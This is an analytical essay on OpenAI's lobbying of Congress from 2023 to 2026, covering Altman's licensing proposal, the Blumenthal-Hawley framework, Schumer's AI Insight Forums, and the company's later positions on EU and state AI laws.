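By the summer of 2023, OpenAI's outreach had won the company an unusually warm reception in Congress. The outreach probably helped get licensing into a Senate proposal that September, but it did not lead to a law, and OpenAI has since stopped calling for licensing.

### How lawmakers saw OpenAI

In June 2023, while the campaign was still going on, The New York Times wrote that Altman's strategy "appears to be working" and that he had "thawed icy attitudes" towards Silicon Valley. Senator Blumenthal told the newspaper that he was used to witnesses with talking points, whereas Altman was "having a conversation". Just after the hearing, Blumenthal had called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which was sceptical of licensing, quoted the remark.

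Axios wrote on the day of the hearing that senators were welcoming Altman "at least for now" and would readily give up their goodwill if AI eliminated jobs in their districts. The evidence of goodwill is also limited, because the warmest remarks came from people who had chaired Altman's hearing or hosted him at dinner.

Senators were again deferential when Altman next testified to Congress, before the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* But he appeared alongside executives from Microsoft and two other companies, at a hearing about beating China in AI. Senators had little reason to be hard on any of them, so their deference may have had nothing to do with the dinners of 2023.

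### Licensing in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators quickly took up the idea of licensing from Altman's testimony. Three weeks after the hearing, Josh Hawley was circulating a five-point outline that would require a licence to create generative AI models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Hawley, who had doubted at the hearing that an agency would work, also included a right for people to sue AI companies.

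In September he and Blumenthal published the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), whose text appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. The framework would require developers of advanced general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants.

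*2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* (Kang, 2023) reports that the senators drew these proposals from two hearings with experts, including Altman. His public testimony is the most direct link between OpenAI's outreach and a legislative proposal. But he was only one of the experts, and Gary Marcus had asked for an agency before Altman did.

The framework departed from Altman's requests in several ways:

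- It named GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. Altman had said licensing was not meant for current models.
- It required developers to disclose essential information about their training data, which Altman had not offered to do.
- It let people sue over harms and ruled out Section 230 as a defence. Altman had been vague about lawsuits.
- It covered high-risk uses such as facial recognition, even if the model was not especially capable. This was closer to IBM's approach.
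- It set strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff, to limit regulatory capture.

OpenAI probably did not control the drafting, since it would have been unlikely to offer its own flagship product as the example. The senators adopted the general design that Altman supported and added obligations he had avoided or left open.

IBM and Google had argued against a new oversight office, Kang reported, but Microsoft's Brad Smith called Hawley and Blumenthal's framework "a strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). At a hearing on 12 September, Blumenthal said that conversations with industry leaders "like Mr. Smith" had encouraged him. He mentioned Altman only to recall asking him what he feared most, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement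 at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

Anna Lenhart, a researcher who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the framework but questioned whether one body could know enough about fields as different as housing, health care and self-driving cars. She told WIRED that this was where she got "a bit stuck on the licensing regime idea" (*Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License*, 2023).

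### Who else was advising Congress

Congressional staff had seen a licensing plan before Altman testified. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, emailed the detailed plan to several people outside Congress and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Politico reported this that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, also advocated licences for advanced AI. In June the head of CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new agency to "license AI software".

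Politico also found that an AI fellow in Blumenthal's office had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, paid for the fellowship with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing but said the senator made "his own, independent decisions on policy". Horizon said it did not direct fellows to particular offices. The connection deserved scrutiny, but it does not show that OpenAI used the fellow to promote its proposals.

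The leading AI developers also disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June because it "looks like picking winners". Members of Congress who followed the debate would have heard this objection from one of OpenAI's closest competitors as well as from small companies.

The broader interest in AI legislation had more to do with ChatGPT than with anything Altman told lawmakers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* traced the widespread concern to the product's release in November 2022. By April 2023 Schumer had promised legislation. He had been circulating a framework "for months", according to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*. The framework would have required companies to let independent experts test AI systems before release. The announcement cited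 AI experts and China's new approach to regulation but did not mention OpenAI.

Altman had visited Washington in January, so he or his staff could have influenced Schumer's early thinking. But Schumer consulted dozens of experts, and millions of people were using ChatGPT by then. OpenAI probably did more to put AI on the congressional agenda by releasing ChatGPT than by demonstrating it to lawmakers.

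Altman's testimony gave supporters of regulation a useful argument, because it is harder to call a bill hostile to an industry when one of its best-known executives has asked for rules. Two days after the hearing, Schumer told the Senate, "Even leaders of the industry say they welcome regulation." He didn't name Altman, but NHPR's *Schumer meets with bipartisan group of senators to build a coalition* (2023) reported the remark alongside that week's hearings.

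### Schumer's AI Insight Forums

Schumer chose to educate senators through a series of closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. He said the usual committee hearings were not enough. More than 60 senators attended the first, on 13 September 2023, along with about 20 technology and civil society leaders, including Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023).

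The show of hands meant little in practice, since people who wanted licences and people who wanted only voluntary standards could both have raised their hands. The Hill reported that participants reached no clear consensus on how to regulate AI or which agency should do it.

Some senators also disliked the format because they could not question the executives directly. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that senators were "sitting there" and asking nothing. Hawley wanted the executives to testify in open hearings and worried that they already had too much influence in Schumer's private conversations. Sarah West had made a similar criticism of Altman's House dinner in May.

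OpenAI took part in at least two of the nine forums. Altman attended the first, and Aleksander Madry, the MIT professor who had briefed House members in April, represented the company at the eighth, on catastrophic risks. Some attendees told Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, that participants had quickly dismissed the theory that OpenAI and similar companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. That isn't strong evidence against the theory, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had people in the room. Neither Axios nor Miller credited OpenAI with the idea for the forums, and its representatives were among about 150 participants.

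In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that endorsed neither "complex licensing systems" nor a pause in research, according to the think tank AEI (2024). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the roadmap proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation and included few calls for explicit safeguards.

By then IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were campaigning against strict rules for advanced models. Ted Lieu, who had co-hosted the House dinner Altman attended, was now co-chairing a House task force on AI. He said he would need to know what specific harm legislation was meant to stop.

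### What Congress enacted

Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," he said that September. By December 2026, Congress had not enacted licensing or any other general framework for advanced AI.

Congress had passed narrower measures. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework had called for a ban on such deepfakes, but the Act's main Senate sponsors were Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, and there is no sign that the Act resulted from OpenAI's outreach.

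Blumenthal and Hawley continued to pursue AI legislation. Their later Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment and would penalise those who refused, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The tests would look for weaponisation and loss of control, dangers similar to those Altman had raised in 2023. Congress has not passed the bill.

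In September 2026, Altman said of his 2023 testimony, "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something," as quoted in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. He had expected a "basic framework" for advanced AI. He attributed Congress's inaction to the speed of the technology and the difficulty of regulating "the right things" without slowing innovation.

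His explanation is partly right, since Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law before language models became a political issue. But it leaves out the companies that lobbied against strict rules and OpenAI's own loss of interest in licensing.

The executive branch has meanwhile set up a voluntary version of the pre-release model tests that Altman wanted to be mandatory in 2023. Under an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before its release. Altman told Axios that OpenAI "of course" let officials review its Astra model this way. The White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, so outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding they are.

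### Lobbying in Brussels and Sacramento

OpenAI was already resisting some regulation before Altman asked the Senate to regulate AI. In a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used European Commission documents to show that the company had sought to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves "high risk", a category that carried strict duties on transparency and human oversight. It also opposed an amendment that could have put ChatGPT-like systems in that category for producing output that people might mistake for human work.

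The European Parliament left the amendment out of the text it approved in June 2023. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so OpenAI may not deserve most of the credit.

OpenAI told TIME that it had commented at the request of policymakers, that the Act had changed substantially since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The timing partly supports this reply, because OpenAI sent the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing. But in May 2023, the month of the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

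Neither OpenAI's position in Brussels nor its position in Washington would have burdened the company much in the short term. In Brussels it argued against strict duties for the models it already had, and in Washington Altman wanted licences for more capable future models. He was still sincere about regulation, at least in the limited sense that he described the same kind of rule in several settings.

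In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, although the bill's requirements resembled Altman's own requests to the Senate. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill did not require licences but called for outside audits of advanced models, safety protocols before deployment and reports of incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

One defence is that OpenAI objected to a state making the rules, since Altman had asked for federal ones. It is reasonable to object to 50 different sets of requirements, but less convincing when Congress has passed nothing and the bill contains much of what the company had requested. Lapowsky reported that some OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting the bill, and that the company's strategy chief told staff they could.

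### Which positions changed

In his Senate testimony of May 2025, Altman still wanted "sensible regulation" but said it should not "slow us down". Goldman noted that he barely discussed safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023. OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026 is more specific and returns to several of the earlier requests (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Altman in May and June 2023 | OpenAI in June 2026 |
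|---|---|---|
| Federal rules for the most capable models | Asked Congress for them | Still asks Congress for them |
| Licensing | Required, and an agency could withdraw a licence | Not in the agenda |
| Government body | A new agency | The existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Testing | Mandatory tests and independent audits | Mandatory government evaluations and a system of independent assessors |
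| State laws | Not among his proposals | Supports three, but wants a federal law to override state rules on the same risks |

The main change is that OpenAI no longer asks for the government to have the power to refuse permission to release a model. Officials could learn from a mandatory evaluation that a model is dangerous, but the agenda does not include a power to block its release.

OpenAI has also changed its approach to the states since SB 1047. It now supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which emphasise public reporting and whistleblower protection. It did not endorse SB 53 before Newsom signed it, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence.

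OpenAI's agenda does not explain why the company dropped licensing, beyond a general principle that it should be ready to "update our positions as we learn more". OpenAI may have concluded that licensing would never pass, or decided that it no longer wanted it. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, published in April 2026, took a more cynical view of such proposals, saying that companies can propose ambitious ideas that are unlikely to become law and later claim that they warned Washington.

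### From Makanju's team to a lobbying operation

OpenAI's work in Washington became more conventional after its first lobbyists registered in October 2023. The law firm Akin Gump joined them on 21 November, four days after the board removed Altman. Bloomberg Law reported that the firm's team included Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to Schumer, and Ed Pagano, Barack Obama's former liaison to the Senate.

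OpenAI spent $5.01 million on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025 and another $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. The 2026 figure is nearly double the earlier quarterly average of about $560,000, which covers nine quarters because OpenAI reported no lobbying before October 2023. The group describes the spending as an effort to "stymie regulation", but companies don't have to disclose in lobbying filings which side they took on the issues they list.

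Federal filings also leave out state lobbying. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that the company's policies had a better chance in the states. In Texas alone, OpenAI spent at least $899,000 on lobbying in 2025 and 2026.

Lehane had advised Altman during the board crisis and joined the company in early 2024. That August he replaced Makanju as head of policy. A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI had "involuntarily bumped" her to a less prominent role. The company declined to comment on personnel, so this account has only one anonymous source. Makanju stayed on as vice president of global impact, and in 2026 she took a post at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

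OpenAI's politics have become more combative since Makanju left the policy job. Greg Brockman, its president, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums) that has attacked a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Lapowsky reported that Lehane had helped create the group, which raised $125 million in 2025, about 25 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in three years. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs, that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that it did not direct Leading the Future.

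Former officials remember Makanju's period more fondly than Lehane's. One from the Biden administration told Lapowsky that she "genuinely cared about AI safety", though he had not worked directly with Lehane and could not compare them. An official from the Obama administration said she wanted OpenAI to "be seen as a constructive player". But Lehane alone does not explain the company's resistance to regulation. OpenAI sent its paper to Brussels while Makanju was head of public policy, and it says it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane took over.
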